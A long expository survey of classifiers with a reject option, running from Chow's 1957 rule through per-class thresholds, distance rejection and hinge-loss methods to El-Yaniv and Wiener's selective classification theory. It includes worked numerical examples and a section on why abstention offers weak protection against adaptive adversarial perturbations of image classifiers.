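# Classifiers that can abstain, from Chow's rule to deep selective networks, and why they fail under adversarial perturbation

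## Classifiers that can abstain, and inputs altered to fool them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog". An ordinary classifier always answers, but a selective classifier, also called a classifier with a reject option, may decline when it is unsure and leave the input to a person or a slower procedure. By abstaining on some inputs, it makes fewer mistakes on the rest. The idea dates from the 1950s. A newer line of research concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier err. A practical question is whether abstaining when unsure also protects a classifier against someone trying to fool it.

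Mail sorting is an old example of abstention that is still in use. A machine reads the address on each envelope and sends an image to a clerk when it cannot make out the writing. *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (USPS, 2024) reports that the US Postal Service's machines could by then read about 99 percent of addresses, up from fewer than half in the 1990s. The last centre for illegible addresses, in Salt Lake City, still received about 2.3 million images a day.

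In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples) on zip code digits from mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office. The network got 3.4% of 2,707 test images wrong when it had to classify every one. To bring the error rate down to 1%, the team had to reject 5.7% of the images, or 9% on the handwritten ones alone. The 5.7% would have left a clerk about 154 images to read, more than half of which the network would have read correctly. These rejection figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose its rejection thresholds on the same test images.

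### The parts of a selective classifier

Here x is an image, y is the digit its writer meant, and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the label it gives the image.

Some images are inherently ambiguous. Suppose that among identical-looking handwritten digits, the writer meant a 4 seven times in ten and a 9 the other three. The posterior probability of the class "4", given that image, is then 0.7, and no classifier can be right about such images more than 70% of the time. Posterior probabilities depend on the distribution that generates the data (who writes, with what pen, to which addresses), so nobody knows them exactly. If they were known, an optimal strategy for given penalties on errors and rejections would be to abstain whenever the largest posterior probability falls below a threshold. This is C. K. Chow's rule from 1957, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) restates.

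In practice, a classifier has to replace the posterior with a confidence score, which is any number it uses to rank its answers from least to most trustworthy. A neural network classifier usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to one. The standard confidence score is the largest of these numbers, called the softmax response. It looks like a probability but may not equal the posterior. For abstaining, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, require only that a score put the answers in a sensible order.

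The selection function g turns the score into a decision, usually by setting g(x) = 1 if the score is at or above a threshold and g(x) = 0 otherwise. The selective classifier is the pair (f, g), which outputs f(x) when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, also let g take values between 0 and 1, so that g(x) = 0.3 means answering with probability 0.3, but a binary g is enough for most purposes.

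Two numbers then describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs only. With E for the average over the distribution, and ℓ equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

### Ten predictions, two thresholds

Here are ten invented predictions by a digit reader, sorted by score.

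| Image | True digit | Model's label | Score | Correct? | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | yes | answer | answer |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | yes | answer | answer |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.97 | yes | answer | answer |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | yes | answer | answer |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0.92 | yes | answer | answer |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.84 | no | clerk | answer |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.77 | yes | clerk | answer |
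| 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.63 | no | clerk | answer |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.55 | yes | clerk | clerk |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.38 | no | clerk | clerk |

Without abstention, the model gets three of the ten images wrong, a risk of 30%. At a threshold of 0.60, it answers eight times, for a coverage of 80%, and gets two of the eight wrong, for a selective risk of 25%. At 0.90, it answers five times and gets all five right, so coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to zero. The clerk then has to read the other five images, two of which the model had right.

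The risk-coverage curve collects these pairs for every threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it for a finite sample by sorting the images by score and recording, at each row, the share of images accepted so far and the error rate among them. For the ten images, the selective risk is zero up to 50% coverage, then 17%, 14%, 25%, 22% and 30%. After the first error, each correct answer lowers the risk because it adds an accepted image without adding an error. The same procedure is now used to evaluate medical classifiers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) keeps the most confident fraction of test predictions, defers the rest, and reports the error rate among those it kept.

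Neither number means much alone, since a system can achieve a low selective risk by rarely answering. Selective risk counts the errors that nobody will check. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, such as a wrong diagnosis that the system has accepted.

Only the order of the scores matters here. If someone squared every score in the table and moved the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81, the same five images would pass. Calibration is therefore a separate property. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if its answers with score 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score.

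### The assumption about future inputs

The perfect record at threshold 0.90 is based on five images. A selective classifier with a true selective risk of 45% would still get five accepted images right about one time in twenty. A larger sample reduces this uncertainty, but any conclusion about future images still depends on how they relate to the images tested.

The usual link is the assumption that both are drawn independently from one distribution, or are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). Under this assumption, tomorrow's envelopes come from the same mix of writers, pens and scanners as yesterday's, and each is a separate draw. Most guarantees for abstention use it. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopt it for their training samples, and Geifman and El-Yaniv need it for their guarantee that the true selective risk will stay under a chosen limit with high probability.

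The assumption fails fairly often in ordinary use, for example when a post office buys a new scanner or starts to handle mail from a country where people put a bar through their sevens. This does not always do harm. The printed digits in Le Cun and colleagues' test set came from fonts that were absent from the training set, and the network still made all its errors on handwriting. Rabanser and Papernot, however, compared selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. On small photographs, the classifiers fell further behind the ideal as the amount of artificial corruption increased. They also fell behind on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The scores no longer identified the easy inputs, and the classifiers made some errors with high confidence.

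Detecting inputs of an unknown kind, such as a letter B in the zip-code box, is a different task. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls it novelty rejection, and uses the term ambiguity rejection for cases like the scrawl between a 4 and a 9. A cleanly written 4 with a few faintly altered pixels fits neither category very well, at least to a human eye, because it is a digit and a clerk would read it at once.

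### Perturbations and their size

An attacker breaks the i.i.d. assumption by searching for an input that the model gets wrong instead of drawing one at random. A very rare failure is then as useful to the attacker as a common one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

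An adversarial perturbation is a change of limited size to an input that makes the model err. Given an image x with true label y, the attacker wants an altered image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where f is the classifier, D is a stated distance and ε is the limit. Without the limit, the attacker could turn a 4 into a 9 with a pen, and "9" would then be the right answer. If ε is small enough, the true digit presumably stays the same, so a changed label is an error.

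Research in this field mostly uses two distances to measure how much an attack changes an input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both on images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

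The L-infinity and L2 distances can rank the same two changes differently. If an attacker shifts all 256 pixels in a 16-by-16 image of a digit by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 1.6. If the attacker flips one pixel from black to white, both distances are 1. The shift is smaller than the flip in L-infinity distance but larger in L2 distance. So a claim of robustness "at ε = 0.1" is incomplete unless it specifies the distance.

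Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, but the changes can be too small to see. In one extreme case, they made a well-known image classifier err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Carlini and colleagues call the whole model of bounded pixel changes a highly limited picture of real threats. They still defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails against these attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

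### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. A fixed attack follows the same procedure against every defence, such as altering the image in small steps until the label changes, then stopping. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, which for a selective classifier includes the rule for rejecting inputs. The adaptive attacker searches for an image x′ with f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) = 1, meaning that the system accepts the image but labels it wrongly.

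The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same system. At the point where the label flips from 4 to 9, the two largest softmax outputs are equal, and since all ten outputs sum to one, neither can exceed 0.5. A fixed attack that stops just past that point leaves images with scores of about 0.5 or less. A threshold of 0.90 sends all of them to the clerk, so the defence appears to stop the attack completely. An attacker who knows about the threshold keeps altering the image, as far as ε allows, to try to raise the score for 9 above 0.90.

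Carlini and colleagues therefore see very little value in tests against non-adaptive attacks. They want designers to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, except perhaps a small, easily replaced secret such as a key. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terminology from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also call for strong adaptive attacks in every evaluation. They note a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones.

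### Will the model at least be unsure?

The value of abstention against an attacker depends on whether the model gives low confidence scores to the perturbed inputs it mislabels.

The harm from an attack depends on whether the score drops. Suppose an attacker makes the model read image 1 in the table, a 0 with score 0.99, as a 6. If the score drops to 0.45, the threshold of 0.90 sends the image to the clerk, coverage falls from 50% to 40%, and selective risk stays at zero. If the score stays at 0.99, coverage stays at 50%, but one of the five accepted answers is wrong, so selective risk rises to 20%. Raising the threshold makes this worse. At 0.98 the system accepts two images and misreads one, and at 0.99 it accepts only the altered image.

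Abstention has helped catch some adversarial inputs in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (imitation websites that collect passwords) that passes the inputs it marks as uncertain to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. The count covers only uncertain inputs, so it is unclear how many altered pages the detector had confidently passed as harmless. The phishers were also not precisely targeting the confidence score, whereas Carlini and Wagner were by 2016 deliberately producing high-confidence adversarial examples to test defences.

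## Chow's rule and its first fifty years, 1957 to 2008

In 1957 C. K. Chow was working for the Burroughs Corporation, an American maker of office machines, on systems that read characters printed on cheques in magnetic ink. The machine magnetised each character and passed it under a read head, which turned its shape into an electrical signal. A recognition circuit then sampled the voltage at several points along the signal to identify the character. Imperfect printing and circuit noise made the signal for the same character vary, so a 4 could produce a signal that resembled a 9's.

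A designer could use a rough safeguard against misreadings, such as rejecting a character whenever the two best scores were too close. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to look for the best possible rule. The theory assigns a loss to each decision and seeks the rule with the lowest average loss. Some mistakes could have a larger loss than others. For example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. Chow's ideal machine had one channel for each character and one for rejection. Each channel computed the expected loss of its own decision, and a comparison circuit chose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

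By 1970 Chow had moved to IBM. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, treated all errors as equally costly and worked out how many errors a machine avoids for each extra rejection. The reprint volume *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) contains both this paper and Chow's 1957 paper.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs t, where t is between 0 and 1. For a given input, let p be the largest posterior probability. If the machine answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Any other class has a smaller posterior and a higher expected cost. The only other option is to reject, at a cost of t. The machine should therefore answer if 1 − p ≤ t, which is the same as

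p ≥ 1 − t

and reject otherwise. The decision on one input has no effect on the cost of another, so a machine that takes the cheapest option every time also has the lowest average cost.

Suppose a handwritten digit is a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3. If an error costs 1, answering "4" has an expected cost of 0.3. The machine should therefore send the image to a clerk if the clerk's reading costs 0.1, but answer "4" if it costs 0.4.

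Real costs are rarely 0, t and 1, but they convert easily. Chow gives the threshold as t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a right answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer). If an error costs $5, a clerk's reading costs 50 cents and a right answer is free, t is 0.1. With n classes the largest posterior is always at least 1/n, so a machine with t above 1 − 1/n never rejects anything. With two classes and free right answers, this means the machine should never call a clerk whose reading costs more than half as much as an error.

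Chow also proved in 1957 that no rule with the same rejection rate has a lower error rate than his, so a post office whose clerks can read exactly 5% of its mail should also use a threshold on the largest posterior. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* later proved that three formulations of the problem share one optimal strategy.

### Two overlapping classes

Chow illustrated the rule with two bell curves. Suppose a machine must use a single measurement x to choose between two equally common classes, A and B. The measurements are Gaussian with variance 1 in both classes, and their mean is −1 in A and +1 in B. The ratio of B's density to A's at x is e^(2x), so the posterior probability of B is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

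Let t = 0.1. The machine outputs "B" only if the posterior of B is at least 0.9, which requires e^(2x) ≥ 9, or x ≥ ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. By symmetry, it outputs "A" only if x ≤ −1.10. It rejects everything in between.

The machine classifies an input from class B correctly if it lands above 1.10, which has probability 46.1%, and incorrectly if it lands below −1.10, which has probability 1.8%. The remaining 52.1% go to the clerk. The figures for class A are the same, so coverage is 46.1% + 1.8% = 47.9%, and selective risk is 1.8 / 47.9, or about 3.7%. Without rejection, the machine's best rule is to answer "B" whenever x is positive, which gives an error rate of 15.9%.

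The improvement takes a lot of the clerk's time, because the clerk reads 52 of every 100 inputs, including about 38 that the machine would have got right. At the stated costs, rejection still lowers the average cost per input from 0.159, for a machine that always answers, to 0.070 (0.018 for errors plus 0.1 × 0.521 for rejections).

The selective risk of 3.7% is well below t because every input the machine classifies has an error probability of at most t, and most have less. The selective risk can therefore never exceed t, so anyone who has the true posteriors can cap it by choosing the threshold.

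### Estimating errors without labels

The most surprising result in the 1970 paper is that rejection counts alone reveal the error rate. Let R be the rejection rate and E the share of all inputs that the machine answers wrongly. (Selective risk is then E / (1 − R).) If someone lowers the rejection cost slightly, from t to t − Δ, the rule becomes stricter, and some inputs that the machine used to answer now go to the clerk. Each of these has a largest posterior between 1 − t and 1 − t + Δ, so the machine's answer would have been wrong with a probability between t − Δ and t. If these inputs make up a share ΔR of the total, E falls by an amount between (t − Δ)ΔR and tΔR. As Δ shrinks to zero, the two bounds meet:

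dE = −t dR

At t = 0 the machine answers only when it is certain, so E is zero. Adding up the small changes from there gives

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t R(t)

The right-hand side contains only thresholds and rejection rates. To use it, an engineer runs the classifier on many unlabelled inputs, counts the rejections at several thresholds, and multiplies each change in the count by the threshold at which it happened.

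The next table does this for the two bell curves, with 100,000 inputs. As t rises from 0 to 0.10, the machine answers more of them. The third column is the number of newly answered inputs times the middle of the band, and the last column is the expected number of errors, calculated from the exact distributions.

| Rise in t | Newly answered inputs | Estimated errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
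| 0 to 0.02 | 17,370 | 174 | 161 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 10,900 | 327 | 320 |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | 7,960 | 398 | 394 |
| 0.06 to 0.08 | 6,330 | 443 | 441 |
| 0.08 to 0.10 | 5,300 | 477 | 476 |

The estimates add up to about 1,820 errors and the actual figures to about 1,790. Narrower bands would bring the two closer together.

The table also shows that removing the last few errors takes many more rejections per error. Lowering t from 0.10 to 0.08 rejects 5,300 more inputs and avoids 476 errors, or about 11 rejections per error. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0 takes about 108 rejections per error. Chow thought this matched practical experience, in which engineers had to reject an excessive number of characters to remove the residual errors.

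The trade-off can also be abrupt. In another of Chow's examples, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other between 0.5 and 2.5. Where they overlap, the posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3 everywhere. The machine can classify every input in the overlap, for an error rate of 1/8 and no rejections, or reject them all, for a rejection rate of 3/8 and no errors. It can get a result in between only by rejecting some of these inputs at random.

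Chow's practical motive was to reduce the work of labelling. A person usually has to look at the character to find an error, whereas the machine can record its own rejections. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, extended the idea by averaging 1 − p over unlabelled inputs to estimate the error rate without rejection. They showed that this estimate varies less from sample to sample than a count of actual errors. For the bell curves, their bound implies that the average needs at most 41% as many inputs as the count for the same precision. They explained that a count records each input as either right or wrong, while 1 − p can take any value in between.

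All of this depends on correct posteriors. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right 80% of the time, the calculation gives an error rate of 1% for them instead of 20%. Fukunaga and Kessell found that the error rate they calculated from rejections was too low when they estimated the parameters of Gaussian distributions from data. Chow saw that such discrepancies could be useful, because an engineer with some labels can compare the measured trade-off between errors and rejections with the predicted one and revise the model if they disagree.

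Measured curves of error rate against rejection rate also became a way to compare machines. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, used results from over twenty-five organisations that had submitted labels and confidence scores for a test on handwritten digits. They found that a three-parameter formula fitted the curves very well for rejection rates up to 15%.

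### Estimated posteriors and one threshold per class

Chow admitted in 1957 that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get. Later researchers had to study how the rule behaves when the posteriors are only estimates.

In the example of the two bell curves, suppose that 73% of the training examples are from class B, although A and B are equally common in use. The model's posteriors are then too high for B. With a threshold of 0.9, it rejects inputs between −1.60 and 0.60 instead of between −1.10 and 1.10. Coverage is 49.5%, about the same as before, but selective risk rises from 3.7% to 6.0%. The model labels many inputs B that it should reject, and rejects many that it could safely label A. Changing the threshold does not fix this, because it only widens or narrows the rejected interval, which stays centred on −0.5 instead of zero.

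Two thresholds, one for each class, fix this. If the model has to reach 0.96 before it answers "B" but only 0.77 before it answers "A", it rejects exactly the inputs between −1.10 and 1.10. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) proposed this for any number of classes in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They argued that posterior estimates are usually good where the classes are well separated and poor where they overlap, which is where the decision to reject matters most. Their rule finds the class with the largest estimated posterior, then compares that posterior with that class's own threshold.

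Fumera and colleagues also report a proof that for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds gives an accuracy on the answered inputs at least as high as Chow's rule does with the same estimates. Setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule, so the best set can't do worse. The difficulty is finding thresholds that do better. Their search starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step, it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection without exceeding a limit on the rejection rate. This search can miss the best combination.

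Fumera and colleagues tested the rule on remote-sensing data from farmland near the English village of Feltwell, where a classifier had to distinguish five kinds of field, including sugar beets, potatoes and bare soil. Each of the 10,944 pixels had 15 brightness values from optical and radar sensors. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, using a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. A small neural network gave similar results. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels they used to measure accuracy. A rule with five adjustable thresholds can fit the quirks of a test set more closely than a rule with one, so the real advantage was probably smaller than it looked.

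Class thresholds are also limited because they change the cut-off for each predicted class but not the order of the model's scores within it. If a model scores a wrong "B" higher than a right one, no threshold can reject the wrong one and keep the right one.

Yau and Manry had earlier used separate thresholds for a different purpose, to equalise error and rejection rates across classes. A single threshold can leave one class with far more errors or rejections than another, which may matter even if the overall trade-off is good.

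### Inputs unlike any known class

Chow's rule only compares the known classes with each other, so it can give a confident answer even when none of them fits. If the machine with the two bell curves measures x = 8, the input is seven standard deviations from the mean of B and nine from the mean of A. The machine answers "B", with a calculated chance of error of about one in nine million. But the input is more likely to be something else, such as a smudge or a letter from another alphabet.

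Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, traces the problem to the posteriors summing to one, which leaves no probability for an unknown class. Adding an "unknown" class does not solve it, because nobody has a training sample that represents everything the designers did not anticipate.

In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson proposed a second test. They called Chow's kind of rejection an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject, for inputs far from all the training data. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, give both as formulas. The distance reject uses the mixture density

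f(x) = P(A) f(x | A) + P(B) f(x | B)

where P(A) is the share of inputs from class A and f(x | A) is the density of its measurements. This is a measure of how common inputs like x are, whatever their class. The classifier rejects x for distance if f(x) is below a chosen limit, and for ambiguity if the largest posterior is below 1 − t.

With the bell curves, the density is about 0.23 at x = 1 and about 5 × 10⁻¹² at x = 8. A density limit of 0.01 rejects everything beyond about ±3.45, including the input at 8 but only 0.7% of ordinary inputs. The ambiguity threshold follows from the costs, but there is no such formula for the density limit. It depends on how often unknown objects turn up and what they look like, and the training data contain no information about either.

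The study of catalytic converters shows how the two tests work together. Regulators required cars to detect a converter that had aged past the emission limit. The engineers had measurements from only two converters, one fresh and one aged exactly to the limit, because ageing more on an engine bench would have cost too much. A half-aged converter, which is still legal, resembled neither of these, and neither did one aged far beyond the limit. An ordinary distance reject would have flagged both as unknown without telling them apart. Boatas and colleagues therefore defined two extra regions, one on the good side of the aged converter's measurements and one on the bad side, and treated the rejected inputs in each as a separate class. They had not yet measured the rate of false alarms on the road.

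Both basic tests need estimates of probability densities, which are hard to get when each input has many measurements. Dubuisson and Masson also considered a simpler version that uses the average distance from the input to its nearest training examples. Dalitz's survey covers several refinements, with mixed results. One measure divides the distance to the nearest training example by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour. Its inventors, Tax and Duin, could not detect outliers with it in their first experiments, and later succeeded only on one data set with very few training examples per class.

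An input can also be ambiguous between some classes and clearly not belong to the others. For the scrawl between a 4 and a 9, a rule by Ha returns both digits and excludes the other eight. Le Capitaine and Frélicot's *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (2012) orders the options by how many classes the classifier returns: none (a distance reject), one (an answer), several, or all (Chow's rejection). *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, and calls rejecting the unfamiliar ones novelty rejection.

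A distance reject is poorly suited to detecting small adversarial perturbations. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, the image's average distance to its nearest training examples can grow by at most ε, provided both are measured with the same metric. A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary images will therefore accept many altered ones too.

### Reliability scores for neural networks

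In the 1990s, researchers who worked with neural networks often did not trust the outputs as probabilities. In 1995, Cordella, De Stefano and colleagues proposed a reject option for multilayer perceptrons, the standard neural networks of the time, and De Stefano and colleagues extended the approach in 2000. They computed a reliability score from the network's outputs and chose a threshold for it by experiment.

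*Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Naples, describes this approach. It gives the same two causes of unreliable answers as Dubuisson and Masson. The input may be very different from the training samples, or it may lie in a region where the classes overlap. Each cause has its own score, and a simple way to combine the scores is to take the lower of the two.

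A common score for overlap is 1 minus the ratio of the second-largest output to the largest. If the largest posterior is 0.5, a runner-up of 0.45 gives a score of 0.1, and a runner-up of 0.1 gives 0.8. Chow's rule treats the two inputs alike, since the answer has an even chance of being wrong in both cases. Le Capitaine and Frélicot point out that a rule based on the ratio no longer minimises the expected cost. It may still be useful when the outputs are not real posteriors and the gap between the top two predicts errors better than the largest one does.

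One can choose the threshold by trying various values on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. In the earlier table of ten digits, where an error costs 1 and a clerk's reading costs 0.1, a threshold of 0.90 produces five rejections and no errors, which cost 0.5 in total. A threshold of 0.60 produces two rejections and two errors, which cost 2.2. The scores need not be probabilities for this calculation, but it does require labels, which Chow's method for known posteriors did not.

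The slides summarise the costs in a single number:

(cost of an error − cost of a rejection) / (cost of a rejection − cost of a right answer)

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection 0.1 and a correct answer 0. Rejecting an input that the classifier would get wrong lowers the total loss by 0.9, and rejecting one it would get right raises it by 0.1. The ratio of these amounts is 9, so rejecting a group of inputs lowers the total loss as long as the group contains more than one error for every nine correct answers.

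The slides also propose training a second classifier to decide when to reject. Trainers run the first classifier on labelled examples, mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and train the second classifier to predict these marks from the input. This works even if the first classifier outputs only a label. The second classifier's task may be easier than the original one because it has only two outcomes to tell apart, but it needs enough examples of the first classifier's mistakes.

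### Learning the rejection rule directly

By the 2000s, statisticians had begun to ask how close a rule learned from a limited sample could come to Chow's. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, let η(x) be the posterior probability of +1. Chow's rule rejects when η(x) is between t and 1 − t. The obvious way to learn it is to estimate η from the data and plug the estimate into the rule. Herbei and Wegkamp analysed such plug-in rules in 2006. They found that how much the expected loss exceeds that of Chow's rule depends on how accurate the estimate is and how often η(x) falls near t or 1 − t. If 1 − t is 0.9, estimating η(x) as 0.97 when it is really 0.99 doesn't change the decision, but estimating it as 0.89 when it is really 0.91 makes the rule reject an input that Chow's rule would classify.

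This suggests that estimating η everywhere is more work than the problem requires. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rejection cost is 0.2, so once η is clearly above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

An alternative is to search for the rule with the lowest loss on the training examples, without estimating probabilities. But this loss changes in jumps. A small adjustment to the rule usually changes no decision, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction to search. Ordinary classification has the same problem, and support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier at the time, avoid it by using a substitute called the hinge loss. The classifier computes a number f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. If y is the true label, the product z = y f(x) is positive for a right answer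 and negative for a wrong one, and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z). The hinge loss has no jumps and is convex (bowl-shaped), so a search that keeps going downhill will reach the minimum.

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, adapted this loss to rejection. The classifier now rejects when f(x) is close to zero. With t for the cost of a rejection (they call it d), where t is at most ½, their loss is

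φ(z) = 1 − az, if z < 0

φ(z) = 1 − z, if 0 ≤ z < 1

φ(z) = 0, if z ≥ 1

with a = (1 − t)/t. The only change from the ordinary hinge loss is the steeper slope for wrong answers. At t = ½, where rejection is never worthwhile, a is 1 and the ordinary loss returns. At t = 0.1, a is 9, the same number as in the Naples cost ratio.

The steeper slope is enough to make the function f that minimises the expected loss follow Chow's rule. For a given x, the expected loss is made of straight segments that meet at f(x) = −1, 0 and +1, so its lowest point is at one of these three values. If f(x) = +1, the expected loss is (1 − η)/t, because the loss is zero when the label is +1 and 1 + a = 1/t when it is −1. If f(x) = −1, the expected loss is η/t, and if f(x) = 0, it is 1. Multiplying all three by t gives 1 − η, η and t, which are the expected costs of answering "+1", answering "−1" and rejecting.

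A function learned from data will not take exactly these three values, so Bartlett and Wegkamp recommend rejecting when f(x) is between −½ and ½. They prove that if the classifier's average hinge loss is above the minimum by some amount, its average cost is above that of Chow's rule by at most 2t times that amount. For the two bell curves with t = 0.1, Chow's rule has an average cost of 0.070, so a classifier whose average hinge loss is within 0.05 of the minimum would have an average cost of at most 0.080. They also show that standard optimisation software can train a support vector machine with this loss.

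How fast the extra loss shrinks with more data again depends on how often η(x) falls near the critical values, t and 1 − t. Bartlett and Wegkamp assume that the probability of η(x) lying within a distance u of either value is at most a constant times u^α, so a larger α means fewer inputs near them. For the simplest families of functions, the part of their bound due to the finite sample size n shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). With α = 0, a hundred times more data reduces this part by a factor of 10, and with α = 1, by a factor of about 22. The bound also includes a term for how well the chosen family can approximate the ideal function, and more data does not reduce that term.

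A practical drawback of the method is that the cost of a rejection is part of the loss, so it has to be fixed before training. If that cost changes, for example because a post office hires cheaper clerks, a model with good posterior estimates needs only a new threshold, but a model trained with this hinge loss has to be retrained.

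## El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory of selective classification, 2010 to 2015

The results of Herbei, Wegkamp and Bartlett limit only how far a learned rule's average loss can exceed that of Chow's rule. Someone who has trained a classifier may want separate limits on how often it will be wrong when it answers and how often it will abstain. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, of the Technion in Israel, set out to prove such limits for classifiers trained on a finite sample.

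El-Yaniv and Wiener treat a selective classifier as a pair (f, g) and plot it as a point, with selective risk on one axis and coverage on the other. They call a point achievable if some learning algorithm reaches at least that coverage and at most that risk with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of an unlucky training sample. The edge of the achievable region is the best possible trade-off between risk and coverage. It runs from ordinary learning, in which the classifier always answers, to what they call perfect learning, in which the classifier must never be wrong when it answers. The remaining question in perfect learning is how often the classifier can answer.

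### Three goals with one optimal rule

Users of a classifier may have different goals. Chow minimised the average loss, given a fixed loss for each rejection. A clinic may find it hard to assign a loss to a rejection and prefer to maximise coverage while keeping selective risk at or below 2%. A post office with a fixed number of clerks needs a certain coverage and wants the lowest selective risk at that coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener argue that anyone who knows the whole risk-coverage trade-off can find the best classifier for any of these goals.

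Vojtech Franc, Daniel Prusa and Vaclav Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule when the distribution is known. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer on x is wrong. Choosing the most probable class minimizes r(x) for every input, which helps with any of the goals, so only g remains to be chosen. If g rejects some inputs with r(x) = 0.1 and accepts an equal share with r(x) = 0.3, swapping the two groups would lower selective risk without changing coverage, so g can't be optimal. An optimal g accepts inputs in order of increasing r(x) up to a threshold, and the goal affects only where that threshold lies.

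For Chow's two bell curves, setting the rejection cost at 0.1, capping selective risk at about 3.7%, or requiring 47.9% coverage gives the same rule.

If many inputs share the same r(x), as in Chow's example of two flat, overlapping distributions, the rule may have to accept some of them at random. To keep selective risk at exactly 10% there, the classifier has to answer about 71% of the inputs in the overlap and reject the rest. Minimizing Chow's expected loss never requires random acceptance, because answering and rejecting have the same expected loss at the threshold.

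The proof describes the best rule for a known distribution, but a learner has only examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method for perfect learning does not estimate r(x).

### Programs that can output "I don't know"

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, defined almost the same goal as perfect learning, though El-Yaniv and Wiener later wrote that nobody had considered it before. Rivest and Sloan wanted a program to learn a complicated yes-or-no rule, such as who counts as a dependant on a US tax return, in stages. A teacher would first give examples of a simple part of the rule, such as whether someone is the taxpayer's child or parent, and then examples of parts that build on it. Mistakes about the early parts could cause mistakes about the later ones, so the program had to identify which of its earlier conclusions were reliable.

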